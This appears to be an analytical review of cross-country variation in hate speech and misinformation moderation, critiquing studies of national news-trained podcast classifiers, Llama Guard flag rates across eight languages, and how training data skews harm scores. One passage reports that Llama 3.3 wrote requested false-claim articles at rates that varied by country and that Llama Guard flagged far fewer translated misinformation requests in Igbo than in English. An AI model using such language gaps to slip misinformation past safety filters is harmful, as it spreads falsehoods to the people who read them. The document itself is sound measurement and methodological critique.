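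*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues) is the closest study here to CREHate's crossed hate speech ratings. Each participant saw ten true and ten false COVID-19 headlines from a shared set of 45, of which 30 were false. In one part of the experiment, 8,527 people rated the headlines from extremely inaccurate to extremely accurate. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the UK did. Belief in the true headlines varied much less.

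Countries differed a good deal in how credible they found false headlines on average, but much less in how well groups of raters could tell true headlines from false ones. Arechar and colleagues averaged the ratings of small groups and calculated an AUROC for how well these averages ranked true headlines above false ones. With ten ratings per headline, the AUROC was above 0.8 in every country, and with 15 it was above 0.9 in almost all of them.

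That result doesn't show whether countries agree about individual falsehoods. Crowds in India and the UK could both rate true headlines above false ones but disagree about which false headline is most plausible. Arechar and colleagues also chose headlines of worldwide relevance, which makes countries easier to compare but leaves out rumours that only people in one country would recognise.

Trust may also explain some differences, and it can vary within a country. Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* that reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines in Australia was most apparent in suburban migrant and refugee communities. They argue that past experience can leave such groups with little trust in official health advice. Arechar and colleagues found no significant link between trusting the people one meets and telling true headlines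 from false ones, but trust in the people one meets is different from trust in official health advice.

### How severe is a falsehood?

None of these surveys asked how harmful a false health claim would be. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the US and Vietnam about the severity of 66 types of harmful content. Each participant saw invented posts for a random half of the types. For each post, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled each person's amounts to a common range, averaged the two answers, and ranked the types within each country.

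Countries agreed more about the most and least severe content than about the content in between. For 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. Vietnam and Indonesia formed a cluster that ranked false news as more severe than other countries did. Overall rankings correlated at 0.65 between the US and Vietnam and at about 0.88 between the US and Brazil.

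False news is a much broader category than medical misinformation, and respondents in Vietnam and Indonesia may have been thinking of politics. Each category's rank also depends on the particular post the researchers invented for it. Jiang and colleagues caution that ordinary users may overlook less obvious harms, such as those from selling prescription drugs online. This applies especially to health claims, because how many people a false cure would hurt is partly a factual question that most respondents have no way of answering.

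The evidence about local judgement is weaker for medical misinformation than for hate speech. There is good evidence that belief in health claims and exposure to them differ by country, and weaker evidence that people in different countries rank false news differently. Neither body of evidence measures whether raters in two countries would label the same health post as a violation.

### The same claims in eight languages

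Khan and colleagues show how much a safety model's verdicts can vary without any measured difference in human judgement. Their dataset, GlobalLies, contains 440 requests for articles spreading false claims about subjects including politics, the economy and health. Researchers native to each of eight regions (the US, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries) took the claims from local fact-checkers. The team translated every request into all eight languages they had chosen as the regions' main ones.

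For a larger test, they inserted the names of countries, cities and public figures from around the world into the requests. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 wrote the requested article in English 65.6% of the time when the names came from the US and 83.3% of the time when they came from Eswatini. These figures rely on the model's own judgements of whether it had complied, which matched human labels about 90% of the time. The result shows that changing the country can affect a model's caution even when the template stays the same, although the test measured whether the model wrote the article, not what harm score it would give it.

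The team also ran these requests through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. The table shows the percentage of requests each model labelled unsafe.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 (newest) | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Arabic | 46.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| English | 42.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Nepali | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| French | 37.8 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
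| Turkish | 33.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| Farsi | 31.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Igbo | 9.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and 9.1% in Igbo. The requests are translations of one another, so different subject matter can't explain the gap, and there is no reason to think that Igbo speakers find the claims less harmful. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model had too little training data in Igbo. That seems likely, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since the model flagged more requests in Urdu than in English.

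The categories matter as much as the language. Khan and colleagues attribute most of the increase between the second and third generations to a new category for defamation. That category may now cover a false claim about a politician, but false claims about public health often fit no category. The percentages cover all subjects, so the rate for health claims alone may be quite different.

Models don't always perform worse on translated text. Farid and colleagues used software to translate 286 video transcripts from an English dataset on mental health misinformation into Bangla, then had two native speakers correct the translations. They tested how well small language models extracted health claims from both versions, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted claims that are correct with the share of real claims that the model finds. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 42 in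 English and 64 in Bangla, and Qwen3-8B scored 56 in both. Three other models scored between 3 and 11 points lower in Bangla.

These transcripts were originally in English, so the comparison doesn't test rumours that began among Bangla speakers. It does show that language can affect harm by changing how well viewers understand a video. One video linking vaccines to autism used terms such as "synaptogenesis", the formation of connections between nerve cells, which the Bangla version translated literally. Farid and colleagues point out that some viewers would not understand the translation and so would be less likely to act on it. Literal translation also made a reliable video about the body clock harder to use.

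Farid and colleagues propose scoring videos separately for accuracy, misleading presentation, harm, cultural and linguistic fit, clarity, and how well the model processed them. Separate scores would help show why people in two countries disagree about a video. But the proposed method combines the scores into a single number, giving more weight to those that vary more between videos. In a trial on six videos, harm received a weight of only 3.4% and cultural fit 2.0%.

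The vaccine–autism video had the worst possible scores for harm and misleading presentation, yet it was rated only a moderate risk. Farid and colleagues attribute this to its academic language, which the model processed easily. The tiny weight on harm probably contributed too, and how much scores vary across six videos is a poor guide to how much they matter to viewers. An accurate video about recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder was rated high risk because the model failed to extract any claims from it and a penalty rule then overrode its good scores. Farid and colleagues intend that rule to send such failures to a human expert.

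## What did the study of podcast moderation models trained on national news find?

Chan and colleagues, a team of Spotify and university researchers, first posted their study in December 2023 and later revised it. They wanted to give moderation models some of the background knowledge that local moderators have. They trained a separate language model on recent news from each of ten markets, including the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Malaysia and Hong Kong, and then trained each model to recognise violations in podcasts.

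The locally trained model was clearly the best at finding violations in American podcasts and narrowly the best in British ones, but it was not the best in Australian or Canadian ones. Chan and colleagues think local understanding is a likely reason the US-trained model scored American and foreign podcasts differently. Their experiment can't confirm this, partly because more labelled violations came from the US than from any other market.

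### Predicting survey answers from the news

The method comes from Chu, Andreas and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They started with BERT, a Google model that was trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books. They then trained copies of it further on American news, for example one copy on a week of coronavirus stories from Fox News and another on a week of stories from the New York Times. They call these copies media-diet models.

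To question the models, they rewrote survey questions as sentences with a blank. One sentence was about whether closing most businesses was "necessary" to address the outbreak. Plain BERT gave that word a probability of 0.188. A media-diet model's score is

score = probability of the word and its synonyms after reading the news / probability of the word before.

If a model gave "necessary" and synonyms such as "required" a combined probability of 0.376, the score would be 2. Dividing by BERT's own probability is meant to isolate the effect of training on the news.

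Chu and colleagues compared these scores with the answers of more than 12,000 American adults, grouped by whether their main news source was CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. With 32 questions, two answers to each and four audiences, they had 256 pairs of numbers. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for plain BERT and 0.237 for a much simpler model trained on the same news. The correlation was only 0.104 for questions about consumer confidence. Among these, it reached 0.376 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but was negative for questions about people's own past finances, which get little news coverage.

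These correlations don't show how well the models captured differences between audiences. Plain BERT gives the same answer for Fox viewers and New York Times readers but still reached 0.274, so some of the correlation must come from questions that all four audiences answered similarly. Tracking would require the difference between the Fox and New York Times models' predictions to follow the difference between their audiences' answers, question by question. The models did diverge in at least one example, where the Fox model predicted that more people would call the coronavirus a minor threat than the CNN model did. Chu and colleagues point out that people choose news that fits their existing beliefs, and that the study doesn't measure causality.

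### Three rounds of training

Chan and colleagues studied markets rather than outlets, and rule violations rather than survey answers. For each market, they collected news articles from the previous thirty days and kept up to 50,000, favouring those most prominent on social media. An existing model wrote a short summary of each article, and they trained a separate model for each market to produce these summaries. Each market's model had an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a decoder, which turns vectors back into text. Both started out as BERT.

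Like Chu and colleagues, they chose BERT because it had learned from Wikipedia and books, not from the rest of the web, so they expected it to have fewer cultural leanings of its own. But Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave 14 language models and their variants a political questionnaire and found the BERT family more socially conservative than the GPT models, possibly because of the older books it had learned from. All ten market models share whatever leanings BERT has, so those leanings alone can't explain why two of the models differ. They could still affect how one model scores American content compared with foreign content, and the score shifts come from that comparison.

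In the second round, the models learned to write moderators' rationales, which are short explanations of why a snippet breaks the rules. Each model trained first on violations from its own market and then on rationales from all markets. Chan and colleagues added the rationales from all markets because there were too few local examples to teach a model to write coherent explanations.

For the last round, the researchers kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a classification head on top of it, which produces the harm score.

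The labelled data came from a large podcast platform, where local moderators had marked 2,822 transcript snippets as violations and 4,393 as non-violations. Nearly all the snippets were from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Violations made up 39% of the snippets, far more than in ordinary podcasts, so the models' scores can't be read as probabilities for everyday content.

The non-violations included what the platform's moderators called FYI ("for your information") leads. These were snippets that a local moderator judged to be within the global rules but worth reporting to the platform, because they might signal a new local risk or a gap in the guidelines. The training data gave them the same label as innocent conversation. The models were therefore trained on labels that reflected the global rules but not the local concerns that moderators had recorded separately.

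### Did each model learn its own market?

Before examining violations, Chan and colleagues checked whether training on the news had changed the models. They had every model summarise articles from every market and used ROUGE-1, a standard measure, to see how many words its summaries shared with the reference summaries. Most models improved more on their own market's articles than the other models did. The exceptions were the models for Kenya and Hong Kong, which Chan and colleagues think may have had too little training data.

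This is good evidence that the models learned something specific to each market, but it may not be much more than vocabulary. A model trained on hundreds of articles about Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, will find it easier to put his name in the right place. The same summarising model wrote the reference summaries for all ten markets, so they don't express a local point of view. A high score means that a market's model has learned to predict that summariser's choice of words. Local moderators do need to know the names and topics in the news, but a model can learn those without learning what local people would find hateful or dangerous.

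### Which model found violations best?

Only four markets had enough violations for a test. The table shows the AUROC of each home model and of the rival that matched or beat it. The t-value is the difference between two models' average results divided by the estimated standard error of that difference, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

| Podcasts from | Home model | Rival | t-value | Result |
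|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.948 | all lower | 12.29 | home model best |
| UK | 0.880 | all lower | 2.50 | home model best |
| Australia | 0.918 | UK model, 0.925 | 0.28 | tie |
| Canada | 0.839 | US model, 0.891 | 5.34 | home model loses |

The Australian result is very uncertain because there were few Australian violations. The 95% confidence interval for the Australian model is 0.880 to 0.956.

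The British result is also weaker than it looks. Chan and colleagues randomly split the snippets into training and test data ten times, and their t-tests treat the ten results as independent. But the splits all draw on the same snippets, so a few snippets that happen to suit one model can help it in several splits. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) found that a closely related t-test on random splits too often detects differences that don't exist, and advised that it "should never be used".

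Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction. If σ² is the variance of the results across J splits, the ordinary test takes the variance of their average to be σ²/J. The corrected version is

(1/J + n₂/n₁) σ²,

where n₁ is the number of training examples and n₂ the number of test examples. Suppose a fifth of the snippets went into each test set. Then the factor in front of σ² rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.35, and every t-value shrinks to √(0.10/0.35), or 53%, of its original size. The American t-value falls to 6.6, the Canadian to 2.9 and the British to 1.3. With ten splits, the corrected test needs a t-value of about 2.3, so the US model's two wins survive and the UK model's win does not.

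These figures are only a rough guide. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for paired comparisons, in which both models use the same splits and the test uses the difference between their results on each split. Chan and colleagues seem to have compared two separate sets of ten results, since their tests have about 18 degrees of freedom. If the models did share splits, ignoring the pairing could have made the test less sensitive, which would partly offset the problem.

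The US model's win at home is solid, but training on US news may not be the cause. Chan and colleagues suggest that the US model also won in Canada because it had more American violations to learn from, which could explain its win in the US just as well. They credit cultural training when the home model comes first, but point to the amount of data when it loses.

The rationale round gives the home model another advantage. Each model trained first on its own market's violations and then on those from all markets, so it trained on home violations twice and foreign ones only once. Chan and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test snippets out of this round. If they didn't, every encoder had already learned to explain why some of the test violations broke the rules, and the home model had trained on those explanations most. That could raise both its AUROC and its scores for home violations,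 even if it had learned nothing from the news.

All ten market models beat plain BERT. Chan and colleagues say this is partly because the news brought the models up to date. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the baseline was trained on neither the news nor the rationales. They froze BERT and trained only a classification head. Comparing the market models with one trained on the rationales alone would have shown how much the news contributed.

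The model trained on Indian news also did significantly better than plain BERT on British podcasts. Every market model did better than plain BERT, so this result needs no special explanation, though the researchers suggest it may be a legacy of colonialism and of the English-language media the two countries share.

### The gap between American and foreign violations

Chan and colleagues looked more closely at the US model because it had the most training data. They plotted its scores for violating snippets by type of rule and by whether the snippets came from the US or elsewhere. American violations scored higher for every type of rule. The gap between the distributions was largest for hate, which they attribute to differences in how societies express and perceive it. The gap was also substantial for medical misinformation, where they point to COVID-19 conspiracy theories that became political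 in some places. It was smallest for inciting harm, which they describe as a straightforward violation with less room for cultural interpretation.

These are sensible reasons for people in different countries to disagree, but the plot doesn't show any such disagreement. Local moderators had labelled every snippet in it a violation, so the ideal score is 1 for American and foreign snippets alike. When the US model gives a foreign snippet a low score, it misses a violation that a foreign moderator caught. Nobody asked American moderators about the foreign snippets, so we don't know whether the model is following American judgement. An American moderator might have missed the violation too, disagreed that it was one, or recognised it at once.

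The American snippets may also have been more blatant, for instance if American moderators labelled only the most obvious cases. Chan and colleagues report no statistical tests for individual types of rule. Splitting 2,822 violations by type and market leaves some groups small, so a few unusual podcasts could shift their distributions considerably.

Types of rule are also hard to compare because scores can't go above 1. Suppose being American adds 1 to a violation's log-odds whatever the rule. A borderline hate snippet that would have scored 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a blatant call for violence that would have scored 0.97 rises only to 0.99. The same effect looks large for hate and tiny for inciting harm. If inciting harm is as straightforward as Chan and colleagues say, its scores were probably close to 1 in every market.

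The study cites the US model's strong AUROC on American podcasts as support for the model's higher scores there. But each market's AUROC uses only that market's snippets, so it doesn't show how the model treats American content compared with foreign content.

Most of the foreign snippets came from the UK, Canada and Australia, where one would not expect the sharpest disagreement with Americans. Saakyan and colleagues put Australia, the UK and the US in a single cultural zone in their analysis of safety ratings. People in these countries do disagree, and a US-trained model may well miss references to Australian or British politics. But if the gap in scores is large where human disagreement is fairly small, differences in the training data become a more likely cause.

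### Can reading the news change a classifier at all?

Training on partisan text can change how a model classifies hate speech and misinformation, and Feng and colleagues tested this with much tighter controls. They took RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained separate copies on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out text that might be hateful. They then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation and tested them all on the same items. Only the political text differed, so any consistent difference between the copies must come from it.

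Overall performance varied little. On one of the hate speech datasets, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless text, stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%. On misinformation it ranged from 86.0% to 88.6%. But which copy scored higher on hate speech depended on the group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9, compared with 88.0 for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit forums. On hate speech against Christians, the copy trained on right-leaning news scored 89.6, compared with 87.8 for the one trained on left-leaning news.

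For misinformation, the copies tended to be stricter with claims from the opposing political side. Copies trained on right-leaning text did not flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime but flagged one by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. Copies trained on left-leaning text did the reverse.

So national news could plausibly change a model's scores for hate and misinformation in particular. The hate speech result fits a home advantage if left-leaning media write more about hatred of minorities and American media write more about groups that Americans target. The misinformation result fits less well, because training on partisan media made models stricter about the opposing side's falsehoods, whereas the US model gave its highest scores to American medical misinformation. National news may affect models differently from partisan news. The differences between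 the copies were also mostly small, and Feng and colleagues measured accuracy against one fixed set of labels. They didn't test whether the judgments of a model trained on right-leaning media matched those of right-leaning people.

Training a model for a region can do little to bring its answers closer to local opinion. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compares language models' answers to 94 questions about values with public opinion in India and the US. None of the models, including those built for India, leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, even when the prompts were culturally sensitive. These were general-purpose models answering survey questions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a podcast classifier, but it makes it risky to assume that a model trained on a country's text will reflect that country's judgements.

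### The scores for FYI leads

FYI leads look like a better test of local sensitivity than violations, because local moderators chose them for reasons that the global rules don't cover. The US model gave leads lower scores than violations. Its scores for American and foreign leads did not clearly differ for most types of rule, but they did for medical misinformation and hate. Chan and colleagues write that models attuned to a local context, like local moderators, "may be better at identifying potentially problematic content", and that this can raise the scores of such content.

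But the training data labelled FYI leads as non-violations, so a high score for one is an error by the standard the model learned. That error could lead the platform to take down a snippet that its moderator had decided to leave up.

The error may still be informative. Perhaps the model learned from the news that a topic was sensitive in the US, and retained this despite labels that pointed the other way. A more mundane explanation is that American FYI leads resemble American violations. A permitted rant about vaccines shares most of its vocabulary with a forbidden one, and the US model had learned from more American violations than foreign ones. Anything that raises the scores of American violations would therefore tend to raise those of American near-violations too, and for the same types of rule. The shifts in FYI leads appeared in medical misinformation and hate, two categories where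 the shifts among violations were large, which fits both explanations.

Moderators in each market also picked their own leads. If American moderators reported only fairly serious cases and Australian moderators reported anything unusual, any model should score the American leads higher.

A scale with more than two grades would avoid training a model to ignore these cases. *FanarGuard* (2025), a moderation filter for Arabic language models, predicts a graded score because breaches of cultural norms range from mildly inappropriate to overtly offensive, and because its raters tended to disagree about how serious a breach was, not whether there was one. On such a scale, an FYI lead could fall between innocent conversation and a violation.

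### One snippet about the Voice

Chan and colleagues give one example of two models scoring the same snippet. It comes from an Australian podcast about the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body that Australians rejected in a referendum in October 2023. The speaker argues that the Voice is part of a package that includes a treaty, and calls the Voice a prototype of an "Aboriginal Parliament". Moderators classified the snippet as an FYI lead. The US model scored it 0.129 and the Australian model scored it 0.448.

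Chan and colleagues conclude that the Australian model captures the cultural context better. The scores differ in the direction we would expect if that were true, but a single snippet can't show whether the Australian model gives higher scores to this topic, to Australian podcasts or to everything. At a threshold of 0.5, neither model would flag the snippet. Its official label is "non-violation", so the American model's score is more accurate.

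Both models' written explanations misreport the snippet. The American one refers to a "statement about Albanese meeting in Victoria's Legislative Council", when the speaker had said that the First Peoples' Assembly met there, and it concludes that the snippet contains no false information. The Australian one does identify that the speaker is presenting the Voice as part of a larger scheme, but it also objects to the terms "Aboriginal Voice" and "race deal", neither of which occurs in the snippet as printed. Chan and colleagues count the concern about "Aboriginal Voice" as evidence of the model's cultural grasp. It seems more likely that the model has learned which phrases are common in arguments about the Voice and has produced them whether or not the speaker used them.

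### What local moderators made of the explanations

To test the explanations more widely, Chan and colleagues recruited three people each from the UK and the US and two each from Canada and Australia. Each person ranked four models' explanations of the same podcast snippet, for twenty snippets in all. One of the four models came from the person's own market. The American, British and Canadian raters ranked their home model first more often than any other, but the Australians did not.

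This was a fairly easy test for the home models because their rivals seem to have been the models for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Nigeria, markets that supplied few or no labelled violations. The home models were trained to write rationales on their own market's examples, so their explanations may have been more fluent or relevant without reflecting local culture any better. Comparing the American and British models with each other would have been more informative.

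Agreement among the raters was low as well. Chan and colleagues measured it with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 1 if all raters give the same ranking. They describe it as running from −1 to 1, but W can't fall below 0. With so few raters it is also quite high by chance. If m people rank things at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.50 for two raters and 0.33 for three. The average rank correlation between pairs of raters, which is 0 under chance, is easier to interpret:

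average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

For the two Canadians, W was 0.56, so the correlation is (2 × 0.56 − 1) / 1 = 0.12.

| Raters | Number | W | W expected by chance | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Canada | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| US | 3 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| UK | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

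None of the p-values is significant, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect subtler effects. The confidence intervals are a little more encouraging, since those for Australia (0.59 to 0.83) and the US (0.38 to 0.66) lie above the chance level, though those for Canada and the UK include it.

W measures only whether raters agree with each other. Chan and colleagues take the high Australian figure as a sign that Australians found the explanations more culturally aligned than the British did. But although the Australian raters agreed most, Australia was the only market where the home model was not the usual favourite, so their agreement can hardly count as support for that model.

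### The authors' own reservations

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that having so few labelled snippets from outside four Western markets makes it hard to assess cultural training fully, and that the US and the UK may be too similar to benefit much from specialised models. They suggest adding community news sites, forums and oral histories to the news, comparing summarisation with other training tasks, and examining the biases that language models have before any local training. In the discussion, they write less cautiously that the results "demonstrate" that media diets can effectively adapt moderation to a culture. The summarisation test and the US model's stronger performance in the US are consistent with that claim, but neither isolates the effect of the news on moderation.

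They propose a moderation tool and have built a prototype. A general-purpose language model would consider where the moderator, the podcaster and the audience come from, consult whichever national models seemed relevant, and summarise the results for a human moderator, so decisions wouldn't be left to the national models. Park, Jeong and colleagues later developed a system with a similar purpose, described in *LLM-C3MOD*, after a user study in which moderators struggled with cultural knowledge, sentiment and internet slang in hate speech from outside their own culture. Their system looks up the cultural background of a post and adds it as a note, giving a moderator information to check that a score of 0.448 alone does not provide.

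## How can training data alone make a classifier's scores differ by country?

A classifier learns from its training examples, and examples from two countries usually differ in more than local opinion. One country's moderators may have seen more violations, followed different rules or collected their examples during an election. Such differences can change harm scores even if people in both countries would judge every post the same way. Several of these differences could have contributed to the gap that Chan and colleagues found between American and foreign podcasts.

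### More violations in one country's data

A calibrated score depends on the post itself and on how common violations were in training. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of a violation = odds in the training data × strength of the evidence.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often a post like this one occurs among violations than among harmless posts. Suppose it is 3. If 40% of one model's training items were violations, the starting odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2, which is a score of 0.67. If 20% of a second model's training items were violations, the starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a score of 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model flags the post and the second doesn't, although the strength of the evidence is the same for both.

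| Evidence for a violation | Score, 40% violations in training | Score, 20% violations in training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 20 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 200 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two models' log-odds differ by 0.98 for every post, so both models rank posts in the same order and have the same AUROC. But their scores differ a lot for borderline posts and very little for blatant ones, which again could make hate seem to vary more by country than incitement does.

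The same thing can happen in a single model that can tell where a post comes from. The politicians and places a podcast mentions can identify it as American. If 40% of the American snippets in training were violations but only 20% of the Australian ones were, the model will treat American references as evidence of a violation. With otherwise identical evidence, an American snippet could then score 0.67 and an Australian one 0.43.

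A higher violation rate can also have a cultural cause, because stricter raters find more violations. But the rate depends heavily on what people post and which posts the raters see. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label random samples of tweets from one day in September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They found 167 hateful tweets among 30,000 from India and 52 among 30,000 from the US. At those rates, a post whose wording is 200 times as likely in a hateful tweet as in a non-hateful one would score 0.53 from a model trained on the Indian tweets and 0.26 from one trained on the US tweets. All the raters applied Twitter's own policy, and the study's first author reviewed every tweet that any of them called hateful, so the difference probably comes more from what people posted than from how strict the raters were.

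Violation rates also vary by platform. In the same Twitter data, hate was about three times as common in French (0.60% of tweets) as in English (0.19%). On Reddit, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) found in *Multilingual Content Moderation* that moderators removed 1.85% of English comments but only 0.23% of French ones. The Reddit figures include violations of any rule, not just rules on hate speech, and the French comments came from just three communities. Removal rates across all 56 communities ranged from 0 to 21.74%, so the choice of communities can easily matter more than the language.

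When a category is very rare in the training data, a weak model may fail to detect it at all. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict in which of five countries, if any, Twitter had censored an English-language tweet. Tweets censored in Germany made up 16% of the data and those censored in Russia 1.8%. The smallest model, BERT-Tiny, had an F1 of 78 for Germany and 0 for Russia, meaning it correctly identified none of the tweets censored in Russia. A larger model, Pythia, scored 94.5 for Germany and 85.5 for Russia. Yadav and colleagues conclude that such differences depend largely on the number of examples.

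Violation rates can also distort the tests that researchers use to compare countries. Tonneau and colleagues measured ranking with average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged posts that are hateful, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the hate. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common hate is, since random scores get an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts. Perspective API reached 0.28 on Indian tweets and 0.10 on Kenyan ones, but hate was nearly three times as common in the Indian sample, and both results are about 50 times what random scores would achieve.

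Perspective's average precision was 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish, although hate was almost equally common in the two languages. Raters in both languages followed the same policy, so the gap is more likely due to the model working poorly in Turkish than to Turkish norms.

### Confidence on familiar text

Models also tend to be more confident about the kind of text most common in their training data. Training methods often keep the weights of rare words close to zero, so a slur that appears in two examples adds less to the log-odds than one that appears in 500.

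Suppose the evidence in a home post moves the log-odds by 2, up for a violation and down for a harmless post, but similar evidence in a foreign post moves them by only 1. If the starting odds are even, home violations score 0.88 and harmless home posts 0.12, while foreign violations score 0.73 and harmless foreign posts 0.27. Familiarity therefore raises scores for home violations and lowers them for harmless home posts, whereas a higher violation rate at home raises both.

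The FYI leads in the podcast study can't distinguish between these explanations, because leads often resemble violations, so familiarity could raise their scores too. Ordinary harmless conversation would be a clearer test.

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, show that a classifier can be much worse at detecting hate speech in languages missing from its hate speech training data. They trained a separate version of Meta's Llama 3 on hate speech data in each of fourteen languages and tested every version on all fourteen. The English-trained model had an F1 of 96 on English posts, 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. About half of the training posts in every language were hateful, so differences in violation rates can't explain much of the result.

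But training on a language doesn't always produce the best classifier for it. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian posts did better on Persian posts than the model trained on Persian did. The Persian training set had only about 1,000 hateful posts, compared with 4,500 in each of the other two, so the larger datasets may have made up for being in a different language.

Ye and colleagues also found no advantage for the training language when they trained a model on English Reddit comments and tested it on other languages in translation. It ranked removed comments above kept ones with an AUROC of 0.67 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.72 in French. The French figure is uncertain because the test included only a little over 100 removed French comments. The French removals may also just have been easier to spot, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the model understood French norms better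 than English ones.

### Names, slurs and dialect

A classifier can learn that a word often appears in violations without learning why. Yadav and colleagues looked for such words using Shapley values, which measure how much each word in a text contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without that word, across many combinations of the other words.

For Germany and France, the influential terms included references to the US Senate's 2018 hearings on Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination. In one tweet censored in France, a user speculates about a second gunman on a "32nd floor", apparently in the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. A model can evidently predict censorship in Europe from words about American news. Twitter sometimes censored whole accounts, so these terms may be predictive only because the censored accounts often discussed American politics, though Yadav and colleagues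 don't test this.

Other terms were more local, including the Kacmaz family in Turkey and "MSG" in India, which Yadav and colleagues identify as a religious group. Knowing that such names are sensitive is a kind of local knowledge. But a model that raises its score whenever one of these names appears will do so for a threat, a neutral news report or a message of support. Replacing the name with another in an otherwise identical sentence would change such a model's score.

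Yadav and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to predict the censorship without any training on the data. GPT-4o mini, the best of those they tried in 2024 and 2025, was right 54% of the time, while the best trained classifiers had an F1 of about 93. The two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the trained classifiers had mainly learned which tweets Twitter censored, which doesn't require understanding any country's norms. When general-purpose models explained the decisions, people rated the best model's explanations only 3.64 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. The models had particular trouble with names that required regional knowledge, such as MSG.

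A classifier can also learn to treat everyday language, such as swearing, as a sign of hate. Tonneau and colleagues inspected the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language. On average, 38% of them were merely offensive, with swearing or insults but no attack on a protected group. A country where people swear freely among friends would therefore produce more false alarms.

Researchers found years ago that classifiers trained on tweets tended to rate African American English as more toxic than other American English. Dialect can also lower scores. A US-trained model that has never seen "abbos", the Australian slur in CREHate, may give a hateful post a low score because it doesn't recognise the insult. We should therefore expect errors in both directions, with friendly foreign slang scoring too high and unfamiliar foreign slurs too low. If the model instead scored all home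 content higher, the only error for foreign posts would be low scores.

### Rules, moderators and filters

Two sets of labels can differ because the moderators followed different rules. Ye and colleagues note that Reddit's r/askdocs community allows medical advice, while r/bodyweightfitness forbids it. A comment giving advice about painkiller doses would get a low score from a model trained on r/askdocs and a high score from one trained on r/bodyweightfitness, even if both sets of moderators thought the advice was sound. Two countries' medical misinformation models could differ in the same way if the countries' moderators worked from different guidelines. The scores should then differ mostly on content that the guidelines treat differently.

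Moderators also remove comments for reasons that have little to do with harm. Ye and colleagues examined a sample of removed comments by hand and found that 72% weren't offensive. Some were spam, and one just expressed disappointment with a games console. Moderators had also left up some highly offensive comments. A classifier trained to detect offensive language did well on Reddit comments when the researchers tested it against labels for offensiveness, with an F1 of 79. Its F1 against the moderators' decisions was only 48, because those decisions don't depend on offensiveness alone.

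Filters that choose which posts moderators see can also change how much a word affects a model's scores. Suppose a slur appears in half of all violations and 1% of harmless posts. In a random sample, a violation is 50 times as likely as a harmless post to contain the slur, so the word is strong evidence of a violation. Now suppose an automatic filter in another country sends moderators only posts containing the slur. Every violation and every harmless post in their data contains it, so a model trained on that data can't use the slur to distinguish them. The two countries' models will score posts with that word differently, even if their moderators would agree on every post.

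A mismatch in labels may also explain why some models made for a country do badly there. Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective with publicly available models for India, Nigeria and the US, but found no model for Kenya. Perspective ranked hateful tweets better than the local models in India and Nigeria, but a local model did better in the US. These results are weak evidence against training models for particular countries. Four of the five Indian models were built for Bengali, Kannada, Marathi or Tamil, although the researchers chose India as a country where people mainly tweeted in English. All five were built to detect abuse, which is broader than hate.

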